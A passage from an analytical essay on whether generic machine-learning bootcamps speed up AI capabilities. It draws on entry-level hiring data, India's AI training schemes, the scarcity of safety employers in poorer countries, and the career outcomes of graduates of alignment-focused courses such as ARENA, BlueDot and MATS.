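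In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A company might want much the same from a promising bootcamp graduate. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed somebody to intervene at least once, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

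Employment data from the wider economy fit the idea that beginners are losing out on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. It fell about 11% from November 2022, while employment in the less exposed group grew about 10%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

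*No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 summary by the same authors, uses "displacement" to mean AI replacing workers, not one applicant replacing another. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and it came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. A bootcamp mostly teaches textbook knowledge, though its final project gives a little practice.

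Economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. After the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate rises or leave out technology firms and computer occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

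The paper acknowledges that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in its payroll sample than in national surveys. It presents its results as descriptive and does not yet establish their cause. For bootcamps, the fall in hiring matters whatever the cause, because a graduate who can't get a first job adds no capabilities work. But many bootcamp students are older people changing careers, and the study found no such gap among experienced workers.

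### Whether AI agents shrink or raise a graduate's effect

Automation affects every factor in the estimate except the number of graduates. If firms hire fewer beginners, a smaller share of graduates enter capabilities work. Work is also less likely to go undone when an employer can't fill a post, because AI agents can do part of it. Both changes make the estimated effect smaller.

AI agents could make bootcamp graduates more or less productive relative to other researchers. A graduate who directs several agents may get as much done as a small team did a few years ago. But the median researcher has the same agents, so the graduate's relative output need not rise. It may even fall, because agents take over routine work and leave people to choose problems, judge results and notice when an agent has gone wrong. A course of a few weeks can hardly teach those skills.

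By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, which many employers would find hard to justify for a beginner.

In the invented example, if automation halved both the share of graduates entering capabilities work and the share of jobs that would otherwise have stayed unfilled, the 1,000 graduates would add the work of 2.5 median researchers instead of ten. To get back to ten, each graduate would have to be four times as productive, at 0.8 of a median researcher. A few will manage that, but for most, automation probably shrinks the effect measured in median researchers. The total effect on AI progress could still grow if agents make the median researcher much more productive, because the work of each median researcher added would then contribute more.

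### Start-ups, teaching and local industries

Graduates who never work on a frontier model can still help fund one through what their employers or start-ups spend on access to it. AI companies want more people who can get customers using their products. Denain and Hutcheson found that technical jobs helping customers adopt AI made up 11% of vacancies at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI. That was about the same as the share for research jobs at Anthropic, and more than the share at OpenAI. A bootcamp graduate at a bank or hospital may do much the same job without working for either company.

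Each graduate brings AI companies little revenue. Suppose a start-up founded by bootcamp graduates pays Anthropic $1 million a year. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so even if it spent the whole million on compute, the increase would be about 0.0025%. Displacement could make the increase smaller still, because the start-up's customers might otherwise have bought a similar product built on the same model. Cunningham and colleagues also note that outside investment, not revenue, funds most of AI companies' spending. But a growing market could attract that investment, and thousands of small customers together make up much of the market.

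Founders can have a much larger effect than employees. A successful company creates jobs, so its founder is less likely to displace someone else than a graduate who fills an existing vacancy. If one graduate in several thousand founds an important AI company, that person could speed up capabilities more than all the others combined, and an estimate based on typical graduates would miss this. But the course may not have made the difference, since someone able to build such a company could probably have learned the techniques without it.

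Graduates who teach others add only modestly to a bootcamp's effect unless they reach many people. If each graduate's teaching leads on average to 0.1 more people with the same skills, and each of those people teaches at the same rate, the total number of trained people is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.1), an increase of about 11%. Many of the people they teach would probably have learned the skills anyway through free courses and AI tutors. A graduate who writes a popular course or an open-source tool could have a much larger effect than the average graduate.

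A large pool of trained people may also persuade companies to open offices or investors to back local firms, though the effect varies greatly between countries. Once a few firms have arrived, experienced staff can train beginners and leave to start their own companies, which makes the place more attractive to other firms. Some of this growth only moves AI development from one city to another without speeding it up. Development speeds up only when companies do work they could not have done elsewhere at a similar cost. A single course is unlikely to start this process, but a national programme that trains tens of thousands of people might.

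## Why fast-growing AI job markets matter to the argument

A general ML bootcamp may add more to AI capabilities in countries where AI hiring is growing quickly and few employers do safety work. Its graduates might fill posts that would otherwise stay empty, and those who become worried about AI might find no local job that lets them act on that concern. India is a good place to test this because it has very large AI training schemes and monthly hiring data.

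### Four effects of fast growth

Fast growth could make displacement rarer, because graduates are more likely to fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. But this depends on whether vacancies grow faster than the number of people able to fill them. If vacancies rise by 20% while the number of capable people doubles, displacement becomes more common.

Growth can also raise pay, because employers who can't find staff offer more. Higher pay draws people away from other work, including safety research at charities and universities that can't match it. The Pioneer's *AI skill demand rises over 17-fold in technology jobs, says report* (2026) covers an analysis by the Indian job site Naukri that found higher median salaries among people with AI skills than among those without. Naukri didn't compare AI jobs with safety jobs, and the people with AI skills might have earned more anyway. Most graduates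 of a generic course were never considering safety work, so higher pay mainly draws them from other kinds of programming.

Engineers who become worried about AI find it harder to move into safety work if their city has no safety employers. In London, they can apply to several safety organisations without moving house. In a city with none, they have to emigrate, find remote work or start something new, and will probably stay in their local jobs. A stagnant market could lack safety employers too, but a fast-growing one gives engineers more reason to stay because it offers better pay.

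Professional norms are also still forming in a young workforce. If a workforce grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, about 42% of its members have joined in the past three years, compared with about 14% at 5% growth. Beginners then have fewer experienced colleagues to teach them habits such as testing a model before release, so what they learn on their courses may shape the profession for a long time. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. It is also a reason to add safety teaching to courses in these markets, where the teaching would have more influence.

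### Entry-level hiring in India

AI hiring in India has grown quickly for several years. A document from PIB, the government's press office, cites Stanford's AI Index for annual growth of about 33%. Prokerala's *White-collar hiring rises 5 pc in July, AI jobs surge 33 pc* (2026) reports more recent figures from Naukri's monthly index. Hiring for AI and ML roles in July was 33% higher than a year earlier, and these roles had been the fastest-growing segment for more than two years. By September the index showed growth of 20%, according to ETV Bharat's *AI/ML Hiring Jumps 20% As White-Collar Job Market Stays Steady In September* (2026). Two months are too few to show whether the market is slowing.

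In September's figures, AI and ML hiring of "freshers", people entering their first job, rose 19%, while fresher hiring across all white-collar work rose only 1% and hiring in IT and software services fell 4%. This suggests that India's entry-level AI job market was still growing fast in autumn 2026, unlike the market for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. But AI hiring grew faster for more experienced people, by 28% for those with 8 to 12 years' experience and by 54% for those with 13 to 16.

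The October figures look better for beginners but are harder to interpret. IANS's *India's white-collar hiring up 14 pc in Oct on manufacturing push* (2026) reports a 15% rise in entry-level ("fresher") hiring across all occupations. Part of that rise came from the comparison with October 2025, when Diwali held down hiring. Manufacturing led the growth, and the published figures don't include a separate number for AI beginners.

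It is less clear whether India has a shortage of trained people. NASSCOM, the trade association for Indian technology companies, estimates that the country will need more than 1.25 million AI professionals by 2027, about twice the present number, according to CIOL's *India Approves 1.79 Lakh ICT Labs As AI Talent Gap Persists*. If that estimate is right, displacement might be close to zero. But NASSCOM's members benefit from a larger supply of staff, and the government has no estimate of its own. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in August that nobody had specifically assessed the demand for AI skills or the gap in trained workers.

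Meanwhile, many more people are studying AI. Indian enrolments in Coursera's generative AI courses doubled in 2026 to 12 a minute, or more than six million a year at that rate, according to Business Standard's *India's GenAI course enrollments double in 2026 to 12 per min* (2026). Most of these learners want to use AI tools at work and won't apply for ML jobs. But if even a small share do, the number of beginners looking for AI jobs could be growing faster than hiring, which rose 19%.

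Employers also complain that many engineering graduates aren't ready for work. This complaint and the faster growth in senior hiring suggest that the shortage is mostly of experienced people, whom a short course can't supply. Displacement among beginners could therefore be nearly as common in India as in slower markets. The bootcamp graduates most likely to fill an empty post are experienced programmers who are learning ML.

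### What India's large schemes teach

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.3 billion. The mission allocates about 8.8 billion rupees to training and 0.2 billion to "Safe & Trusted AI", according to figures given to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. Safety is therefore a small part of the plan, at 0.2% of the total. The 43-to-one ratio of training to safety money doesn't compare capabilities work with safety work, though, because most of the training has little to do with making models more capable, and much of the safety money goes to problems such as bias and deepfakes.

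The schemes with the most students barely teach ML. YUVA AI for All is a free course that aims to reach one million learners within a year, according to NeGD (2026), the government's digital governance agency. Vikaspedia's *YUVA AI for All* describes a self-paced course of four and a half hours, with modules on using AI tools to study, create and plan. One of the six modules covers ethics, including the risks of AI and a framework for using it safely and fairly. Indian Defense News' *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates Indigenous AI Innovation* (2026) reports 83,010 completions of the course by March 2026. It also reports 5.4 million completions of AI and technology courses, with subjects including AI ethics and governance, on a training platform for civil servants, though that figure counts a person once for each course they complete.

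The closest public equivalent to a generic ML bootcamp is the AI training in PMKVY, the government's main scheme for short vocational courses. By the end of June 2026, its current phase (2022 to 2026) had enrolled 53,449 people in training for AI-related jobs and certified 25,466 of them. The table shows the five most popular roles from Business Standard's report and the number of people certified in each, calculated from the published rates.

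| Role | Enrolled | Certification rate | Certified (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data quality analyst | 15,469 | 31.9% | 4,900 |
| AI machine learning engineer | 8,986 | 62% | 5,600 |
| AI database administrator | 7,059 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI DevOps engineer (runs and maintains software) | 4,962 | 71.9% | 3,600 |
| AI data scientist | 4,683 | 56.2% | 2,600 |

Only the ML engineers and data scientists, about 8,200 people, trained for jobs that often involve building models. The published figures don't include placements, so they don't show how many trainees found jobs. The scheme has hardly grown during the hiring boom. It had trained 36,584 people in AI by June 2025, according to CIOL, and 39,104 a year later.

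The IndiaAI Mission's own laboratories train people for work even further from frontier research. Sachdeva, writing for the policy institute IMPRI, reports that 5,544 people had registered for courses in labelling and organising data and 1,249 had earned certificates. The government has approved laboratories at another 543 vocational colleges. The Mission also funds fellowships for AI students and researchers, which are closer to research training. It had awarded only 686 of a planned 13,500 when Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance Through Collaboration and Innovation* was published. Sachdeva notes that there is still too little data to tell whether any of this training leads to jobs.

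A separate government programme retrains IT workers. Lokmat Times' *8.65 lakh Indians enrolled, trained in various emerging tech including AI* (2025) reports that 865,000 people have enrolled or trained in it, 320,000 of them in AI and data analytics. CIOL reports a total of 1.63 million for AI, big data and cloud computing. The gap between these totals is a reason not to rely much on any headline number for Indian training.

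### OpenAI's Academy in India

OpenAI and the IndiaAI Mission launched the OpenAI Academy in India, the training programme's first expansion outside the United States, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI and India plan AI infrastructure push*. The plans listed by Entrepreneur included helping to train a million educators to use generative AI, hackathons for more than 25,000 students, and credits worth up to $100,000 for 50 fellows or start-ups for access to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports that more than four million people worldwide had engaged with the Academy's material by September 2026, but gives no total for India.

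In *Future Skills for India*, OpenAI promises to help students and developers "build responsibly with AI", but the Academy mainly teaches people to apply OpenAI's existing models. At launch, it offered developers and non-profits technical guidance and free credits. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to train Indian users. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company is providing Indian institutions with more than 100,000 licences for the education version of ChatGPT. So the Academy probably helps capabilities more through future revenue than by supplying researchers, and each participant adds very little to that revenue.

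### Emigration and local safety employers

Graduates can also affect frontier research by moving abroad. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) cites a tracker of leading AI researchers. Nearly all the Indian researchers in it were pursuing careers abroad in 2019, but by 2022 almost 20% had stayed in India.

Emigration strengthens the case against training in principle, because people trained in India may go on to work at the companies building the most capable models. But the people in this tracker typically studied at an elite Indian institution and then took a graduate degree in the United States or Europe. A bootcamp of a few weeks is unlikely to have changed their careers. Suri reports that India's AI workforce consists mostly of project managers and people who put existing systems into use, and few of them would get a frontier research job in any country.

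Someone who wants to do safety work in India has few places to apply. The IndiaAI Mission has chosen 13 responsible AI projects on topics such as bias, auditing and deepfakes. The government published national guidelines on AI governance in November 2025 and is setting up an AI Safety Institute to test systems and do research. The institute could influence norms while the profession is young and eventually hire people with ML skills. For now, there are probably very few jobs on catastrophic risk or alignment compared with other AI jobs.

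### Nigeria, Latin America and China

Nigeria has even fewer safety jobs. One organiser there, who runs courses on AI safety and governance for researchers and officials, estimates that no more than about ten people in Africa do AI safety work, most of them alongside other jobs. The true number may be higher, since a reader told the organiser about a centre whose work the organiser hadn't known about. Funding is also scarce. A Nigerian programmer who becomes interested in alignment will struggle to find paid work in it at home.

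Latin America's largest AI safety community is in Buenos Aires. It has a couple of hundred members, weekly workshops where people replicate experiments from recent safety papers, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor. But no university in the region has a dedicated technical alignment laboratory, and two of the best-known training programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, have closed. Most people who continue in the field join institutions elsewhere. These cases support the claim about missing safety employers, but they don't show whether entry-level AI hiring in either region is growing as it is in India.

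China is different because it has its own frontier developers, such as DeepSeek. A Chinese graduate could join one without emigrating, so a general course there may be more likely to advance frontier research than the same course in India. It is unclear how many bootcamp graduates get such jobs.

### A field-builder's advice for poorer countries

In 2023 a Brazilian field-builder wrote a forum post advising people who wanted to start AI safety projects in low- and middle-income countries. The post lists "accelerating capabilities instead of safety" as one risk and drawing talent into capabilities work as another. The field-builder had recently met people who had accepted the arguments about AI risk and left such countries for safety fellowships, but ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. The field-builder had also talked to at least three people at an effective altruism conference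 who just wanted to work on AI apps.

These are anecdotes, and the author presents them as such. They are about safety programmes, so they don't show that generic courses have the same effect. But they illustrate how a lack of local safety jobs can matter, because someone who has to go abroad to do safety work arrives in cities where AI companies are also hiring.

The author also worried about how governments would react to talk of powerful AI. Politicians in many developing countries see AI mainly as something they must keep up with, so warning them about it could encourage them to build more. Badly prepared projects could also put off officials and academics, who might then turn to other interest groups for advice.

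The post recommends starting small, for example by teaching a group of colleagues, and asking experienced people for feedback early. It advises against advertising widely at first, and against approaching senior decision-makers without a track record and good feedback from people in the field. The author was uncertain about this advice because public attention on AI might make it better to move faster, or safety field-building might turn out to be harmful and need to stop. One reader replied that accidentally advancing capabilities was less of a worry than before because "the cat is out of the bag". The author agreed, but thought it still deserved some concern.

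A safety organiser choosing 20 participants can follow this advice fairly easily. The advice is of little use to a ministry that wants to train a million people, except perhaps as a reason to have experts review any safety material before it goes out.

### Most of these jobs apply existing models

Defenders of general training reply that most of the jobs it leads to have little effect on frontier capabilities. The Indian evidence mostly supports this view, since the biggest schemes teach people to use AI tools, and Suri expects IT companies to train many of their staff to deploy existing models.

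India does build some models of its own. Indian Defense News reports that the government shortlisted 12 teams in the first phase of a programme to develop Indian models, and that more than 38,000 graphics chips are available to researchers and start-ups through a public portal. It also reports that models from Sarvam AI and others often outperform global frontier models on tests in Indian languages. Better performance in Kannada or Gujarati is useful to hundreds of millions of people, but contributes little to the general abilities that people in AI safety worry about.

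A rough calculation shows how much fast growth could matter. PMKVY certified 8,200 ML engineers and data scientists. If 2% of them went into frontier research, a quarter of those jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, and each graduate did a fifth as much as a median researcher, the scheme would add the work of about eight median researchers (8,200 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2). If fast growth raised the share of otherwise empty jobs to a half, the scheme would add the work of about 16, enough to bring progress forward by about eight hours on the earlier rough figure of five hours for every ten researchers. All three assumptions are guesses, and 2% is probably too high for a vocational scheme.

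### Countries need ML skill of their own

Governments also need people who understand ML in order to test AI systems, regulate them and adapt them to local conditions. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that lasting innovation in poorer countries depends on safety and security, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer stable rules. Its example is Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in 2022 cost about 2.4% of annual national income. The paper also argues that countries that depend on foreign frameworks will miss local risks.

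Language is the clearest technical example. Safety training often works less well when a request is in a language with little training data, or mixes two languages. Brazilian researchers built a test in English and Portuguese of whether models refuse hateful requests about different minority groups, and found that refusal rates can vary sharply between groups. Work like this needs people who are fluent in the language and know how to evaluate a model, so neither a foreign safety laboratory nor a local programmer without ML training could easily do it alone.

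This is a strong argument for teaching ML, but it doesn't show that generic courses are enough. A graduate who can build a classifier still has to learn how to look for dangerous behaviour in a model someone else built. AI training for officials also doesn't always give a government independent expertise. Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026) reports an agreement under which OpenAI will help train India's civil servants to use AI confidently and responsibly. This training may well make them better at their jobs, but a regulator also needs people who learned to assess AI companies' products from someone other than those companies.

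### Whether withholding training would be fair

Many people would think it unfair to discourage ML courses in India or Nigeria because of risks that come mainly from companies in the United States and China. A student in Lagos could lose a chance at a much better income, while American universities kept teaching the same subject to people who live closer to the frontier companies. Discouraging these courses would probably also make officials suspicious of AI safety. The 2023 post points out that Brazilian presidents from both left and right have described environmental protection as a luxury of rich countries, and limits on AI training would invite the same response.

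Withholding a course wouldn't stop people learning the subject. SWAYAM, the Indian government's online learning platform, has over 4.1 million enrolments in more than 110 AI-related courses, and Coursera has millions more. If one bootcamp closed, some of its students would switch to these alternatives. Others would give up, since many people find it easier to finish a course with a teacher and classmates than to study alone. If most students would have learned the subject anyway, the bootcamp makes little difference to safety or to their careers.

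The fairness argument is strongest against anyone trying to prevent training, and much weaker against a safety charity that declines to fund a generic course. The charity takes nothing away from students by funding an alignment-focused course instead, especially if that course is open to people in the same country.

### Safety courses in these countries

AI Safety India runs one such course, Fundamentals of Safe AI, and scheduled its first round for June 2025. The course called for about six to ten hours of work a week, and more during a supervised final project. It covered subjects including alignment, governance and introductions to interpretability and robustness (whether a system keeps working properly in unusual or hostile conditions). Applicants didn't need any background in AI safety, and Python was helpful only for the project, so the course was closer to an introduction than to ARENA's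 engineering programme. It was open to people from any country, and the organisers didn't announce how many they would take.

ML4Good advertised four technical camps for spring 2026, and only the one in South Africa was outside Europe and North America. If that camp had ML4Good's usual 20 or so participants, it would have about one for every 4,000 people who completed the YUVA course in India.

That comparison understates the relative size of safety courses, because most people who complete a four-hour course on AI tools never become engineers. A fairer comparison is with the 8,200 ML engineers and data scientists certified under PMKVY, or about 2,000 a year if averaged over four years. A monthly camp of 20 people in India would train 240 a year, about 12% of that number. Universities and private courses train many more ML engineers than PMKVY does, so the true share would be lower. But even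 a few hundred people a year could matter to a field as small as AI safety if enough of them find safety jobs.

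## What graduates of alignment-focused courses went on to do, and why

In 2023 a reader commenting on O'Rourke and McDougall's report accused ARENA of training potential capabilities researchers, and McDougall defended how the course chose its participants. The rest of the discussion is relevant to the argument's second premise, that graduates of generic courses lack the knowledge, motive and contacts for safety work, all of which ARENA's participants had.

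### A prediction about ARENA's graduates

Another commenter doubted that this was enough. Safety jobs are scarcer, less stable and worse paid, so people who have just learned ML engineering may apply for capabilities jobs they would rather not take. The commenter added that a graduate's first year is a poor guide to what they will be doing two or three years later, though ARENA did seem to be choosing people well.

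McDougall answered by pointing to ARENA's first round, which had finished about a year earlier. It had only five full-time participants, and he was excited about what all of them had done since, including academic internships, interpretability work at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, and independent research on a grant. He thought at least a few graduates of courses like MLAB and ARENA probably did go into capabilities, but would be very surprised if they outweighed the rest. He promised to change his mind if check-ins a year or more later found a "nontrivial fraction" of participants in capabilities work, but wrote that this "doesn't seem at all likely to me".

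A participant in the 2023 round then replied that there was a good chance they would work in capabilities the following year. They mostly wanted to do alignment work, had the knowledge and contacts for it, and were applying to several labs, but had gone several months with partial funding or none. If that continued, they would have to take a job somewhere, and they preferred capabilities work to quantitative trading or a job outside ML.

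The organisers planned to contact participants after about six months. They don't seem to have published any results, and nobody else seems to have checked the prediction. It would be hard to score anyway, because McDougall did not say how large a fraction would count. One person taking a capabilities job would be about 6% of the 16 people in the exit survey.

The early signs the organisers did report are also ambiguous. OpenAI had hired one participant for a team that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, which is safety work on most definitions. Another had reached the final interviews for a research engineering job at DeepMind. The organisers counted this as a success, but research engineers at DeepMind work on both safety and capabilities.

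### What later graduates did

ARENA has surveyed participants in its later rounds on the last day of the course, so its figures mostly show what they planned to do next. The table shows these alongside figures from programmes that checked on graduates' careers later.

| Programme | People counted | When | In safety work | In capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | Last day | 4 had jobs; 24 others were applying or planning to | Not reported |
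| ARENA 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | Last day | 8 had offers; 19 others were applying or planning to | Not reported |
| ARENA 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | Last day | 4 had offers; 22 others were applying or planning to | Not reported |
| BlueDot's alignment course (2022) | 342 | About two years later | 123, up from 18 at the start | Not reported |
| MATS, first four rounds | 72 (46% of alumni) | Roughly six months to two years later | 56 | 1, or 3 with late replies |
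| Nine fellowships, MATS included | 647 | Varies | About 80% | About 4.5% at frontier companies, outside safety teams |

Across the three ARENA rounds, 81 of 88 participants either had a full-time safety job lined up or meant to apply for one, but only 16 of them had an offer. Eight of the 16 were in the spring 2025 round, and four each were in the rounds before and after it. ARENA notes that most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived, and came to get better at jobs they were about to start. There is no published figure for how many of the other 65 got safety jobs.

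BlueDot Impact's 2022 AI alignment course consisted of readings and group discussion, with no ML engineering. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers all 342 people accepted to the course, using their online profiles and a January 2024 survey. By then, 123 of them (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they applied. That is about a ninth of the 1,100 people estimated to be in the whole field in 2025, so either a good part of the field had taken the course or BlueDot counted generously.

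MATS has published more about its alumni's careers, though it is a research programme and not a bootcamp. In 2024, MATS found that 35 of the 72 alumni who replied to its survey had alignment jobs or internships, and another 21 were doing alignment research independently. Only one had chosen "working/interning on AI capabilities". A later correction lists three such people, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first stage of training, where a model gains most of its abilities. Another described their job at the same company as "alignment and pretraining". The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, and could equally have chosen the alignment category.

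In a 2026 forum comment, someone wrote that eight MATS alumni had safety jobs for every one who had a capabilities job. The writer was probably Kidd, since they called the graduates "our alumni" and revised an estimate on a question he had written about in 2023. They gave no sample size or definitions. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS claims that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures are right and cover similar people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

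The increase has at least two possible explanations. Alumni may have moved into capabilities work as their careers went on, as the commenter under ARENA's report expected. Or the 2024 survey may have missed people who had already left safety work and were less inclined to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. About 84 alumni did not respond. If half of them worked in safety and a tenth in capabilities, the true ratio of safety to capabilities workers in 2024 would already have been about 10 to 1, not 56 to 1.

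Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of missing replies by using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. About 80% were still working in AI safety. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that around 30 people worked at a frontier company but not on an explicit safety team, or about one for every 18 working in safety. Some of the 30 may do policy or operations work, and the estimate leaves out anyone doing capabilities research elsewhere. Clay produced these numbers quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and calls them directional. The sample also omits people who never listed the fellowship on their profile, and a third of it comes from MATS.

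AI Safety Camp, where teams work on research projects, appears in Clay's data only because nine people went directly between it and MATS. So some of its participants stay in the field, but the data don't show what share.

### How much the courses caused

None of these figures has a comparison group, and the safety field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. Someone who already wanted a safety job in 2022 had a better chance of finding one by 2024, whether or not they had taken a course.

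BlueDot did more than most to estimate its own effect. Of the 105 people who had entered safety work since applying, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. It credits the course with helping the 85 find better jobs sooner. On these numbers, the course moved between 6% (20 of 342) and 31% (105 of 342) of its participants into safety work. The lower figure is more believable, but even that depends on how the organisers interpreted participants' own accounts.

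Some of the programmes could run a much better test with their existing applicants. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, told Gaspar that a typical camp receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts about 20. If the organisers chose at random among the interviewees they found equally promising, they could compare those who got in with those who didn't.

One camp would be too small for this test. Suppose 30% of people would enter safety work anyway and the camp raised this to 45%. Then nine of 20 participants would enter it, compared with six of 20 people who missed out, and luck could easily produce a gap of three. ML4Good planned 12 camps that year. Over 12 camps, the expected result would be 108 of 240 compared with 72 of 240, a gap of 36, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 21. Drawing lots among all 40 interviewees would mean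 turning away some outstanding candidates, so in practice the test would cover fewer people and take longer.

There is no comparable data for generic courses. Their providers have no reason to count safety jobs, and many publish no job outcomes at all. Probably fewer than 1% of their graduates enter safety work, given how few safety jobs exist and how few of the students have heard of the field. Alignment-focused courses therefore almost certainly see a much larger share of their graduates enter safety work, but several features that generic courses lack could explain the difference.

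### People who already cared

Selection could account for most of the difference. ARENA chooses participants mainly for their technical ability and how likely they are to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. In spring 2025 it made 33 offers to about 350 applicants, and eight of the 28 who came were already alignment researchers. It advertised the next round mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety chat groups and its own mailing list. If the interviewers judge well who wants a safety career, nearly all participants will want one at the end even if the course changes nobody's mind.

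ARENA's own surveys suggest that it changes people's minds only a little. Participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.7 out of 10 before the 2024 round and 8.2 after it. The averages rose from 7.9 to 8.4 in the spring 2025 round and from 7.7 to 8.4 in the autumn. Two people in the 2024 round became less sure, which ARENA reasonably counts as useful, since five weeks is a cheap way to find out compared with a doctorate. (A reader thought that a free weekend hackathon would be cheaper still.)

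Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good also gave more weight to applicants' plans and intentions than to their technical background. Oliveira said the organisers had added a 15-minute interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge. An interview that short is a limited test of sincerity, but generic courses do less to check applicants' motives.

### What lessons on alignment add

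BlueDot's course is the best available evidence on the effect of teaching, because it was almost entirely teaching. The 20 people who changed direction show that a course about alignment can recruit some people who weren't planning to work on it. BlueDot doesn't say how many participants started with no such plans, so we can't tell whether the 20 were a tenth of that group or a third.

Those 20 had also applied for a course on alignment, so they were curious about it, whereas someone on a general ML course may never have considered it. The organisers admit that in 2022 they didn't know who was doing the readings and had only partial knowledge of who attended, so some of the 342 may have had few lessons. That could mean the teaching was more effective than the average suggests, or that conversations and contacts mattered more than the curriculum.

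People can also learn about alignment without a course. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey in which 11% of respondents named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing among the four main influences on their careers, while only 2% named the online version of BlueDot's course. The comparison is unfair to the course, because the essays are much older and reached far more people, but it suggests that many people who end up in safety work have already read the arguments before they sign up for any training.

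### Contacts and confidence

Participants place a lot of value on the people they met. When ARENA asked its autumn 2025 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 of the 26 who answered mentioned personal connections in the field, 13 mentioned confidence to take on safety work, and 11 mentioned ML skills. Meeting people also ranked first in 2024. In 2023, 13 of the 16 respondents strongly agreed that they now had more valuable connections in alignment, though 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need.

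The skills are easier to get elsewhere. Participants in the last three rounds estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them between nine and 11 weeks on average, compared with four weeks of teaching. By that estimate, the teaching saved them less than two months. This doesn't account for the many people who give up when they try to study alone, but participants who had just enjoyed a free course probably overestimated how much time it saved them.

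MATS alumni gave similar answers in 2024. 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentoring. MATS ran a further survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. The most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 people), just ahead of a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). A written summary of the results contradicts these counts by putting connections and CVs ahead of skill. The safest reading is that alumni benefited in several ways, none of which dominated.

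*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes accounts of how personal contacts helped people into AI safety work. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, said that older students in Harvard's AI safety group kept prompting him to apply for things, including the interpretability bootcamp REMIX. The bootcamp introduced him to a shared office of safety researchers, and he then applied for an internship at Redwood. Adam Kaufman met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a student retreat and thinks that talking to him probably made the difference in getting his current job at Redwood. The piece openly describes these examples as cherry-picked, since they were chosen because the people now do important work. Many others presumably attended the same retreats and went into unrelated careers.

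McDougall describes a similar experience. He left his job for full-time alignment work after the second round of MLAB, before he was ready to apply for permanent positions. He credited the people and the sense of community as much as the training, and argued from this that graduates don't simply acquire a skill and then choose whether to use it for safety or capabilities. This is plausible, but it also means that a generic course isn't neutral, because its students also join a community, mostly of people who have or want ordinary technology jobs.

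### Whether there is a job to go to

Others describe the same difficulty as the ARENA participant with no funding. One MATS alumnus had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their circumstances and found short-term grants too stressful to try again. Another alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. In the 2024 survey, 39% of respondents said that job recommendations would help them. O'Rourke and McDougall listed the number of open positions as something to consider before running ARENA again, and concluded that there were enough to make it worthwhile.

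Money sometimes determines whether people go into safety research. Marius Hobbhahn had the skills and wanted to do it, but he worried about whether it was financially responsible. He says a personal grant left him with "no excuse anymore". He went on to MATS, where he worked out a research agenda and found his first colleagues, and he thinks Apollo Research would not exist without the programme.

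What graduates go on to do depends on both their motives and the job market, and neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. Hobbhahn might have given up without the grant, but a grant makes no difference to a general bootcamp graduate who doesn't want to apply for it. The evidence for both effects is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have compared graduates from years when safety funding was plentiful with those from years when it was scarce. ARENA and MATS have run in both kinds of year and could make this comparison from their own records.

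### The Cambridge camp of January 2023

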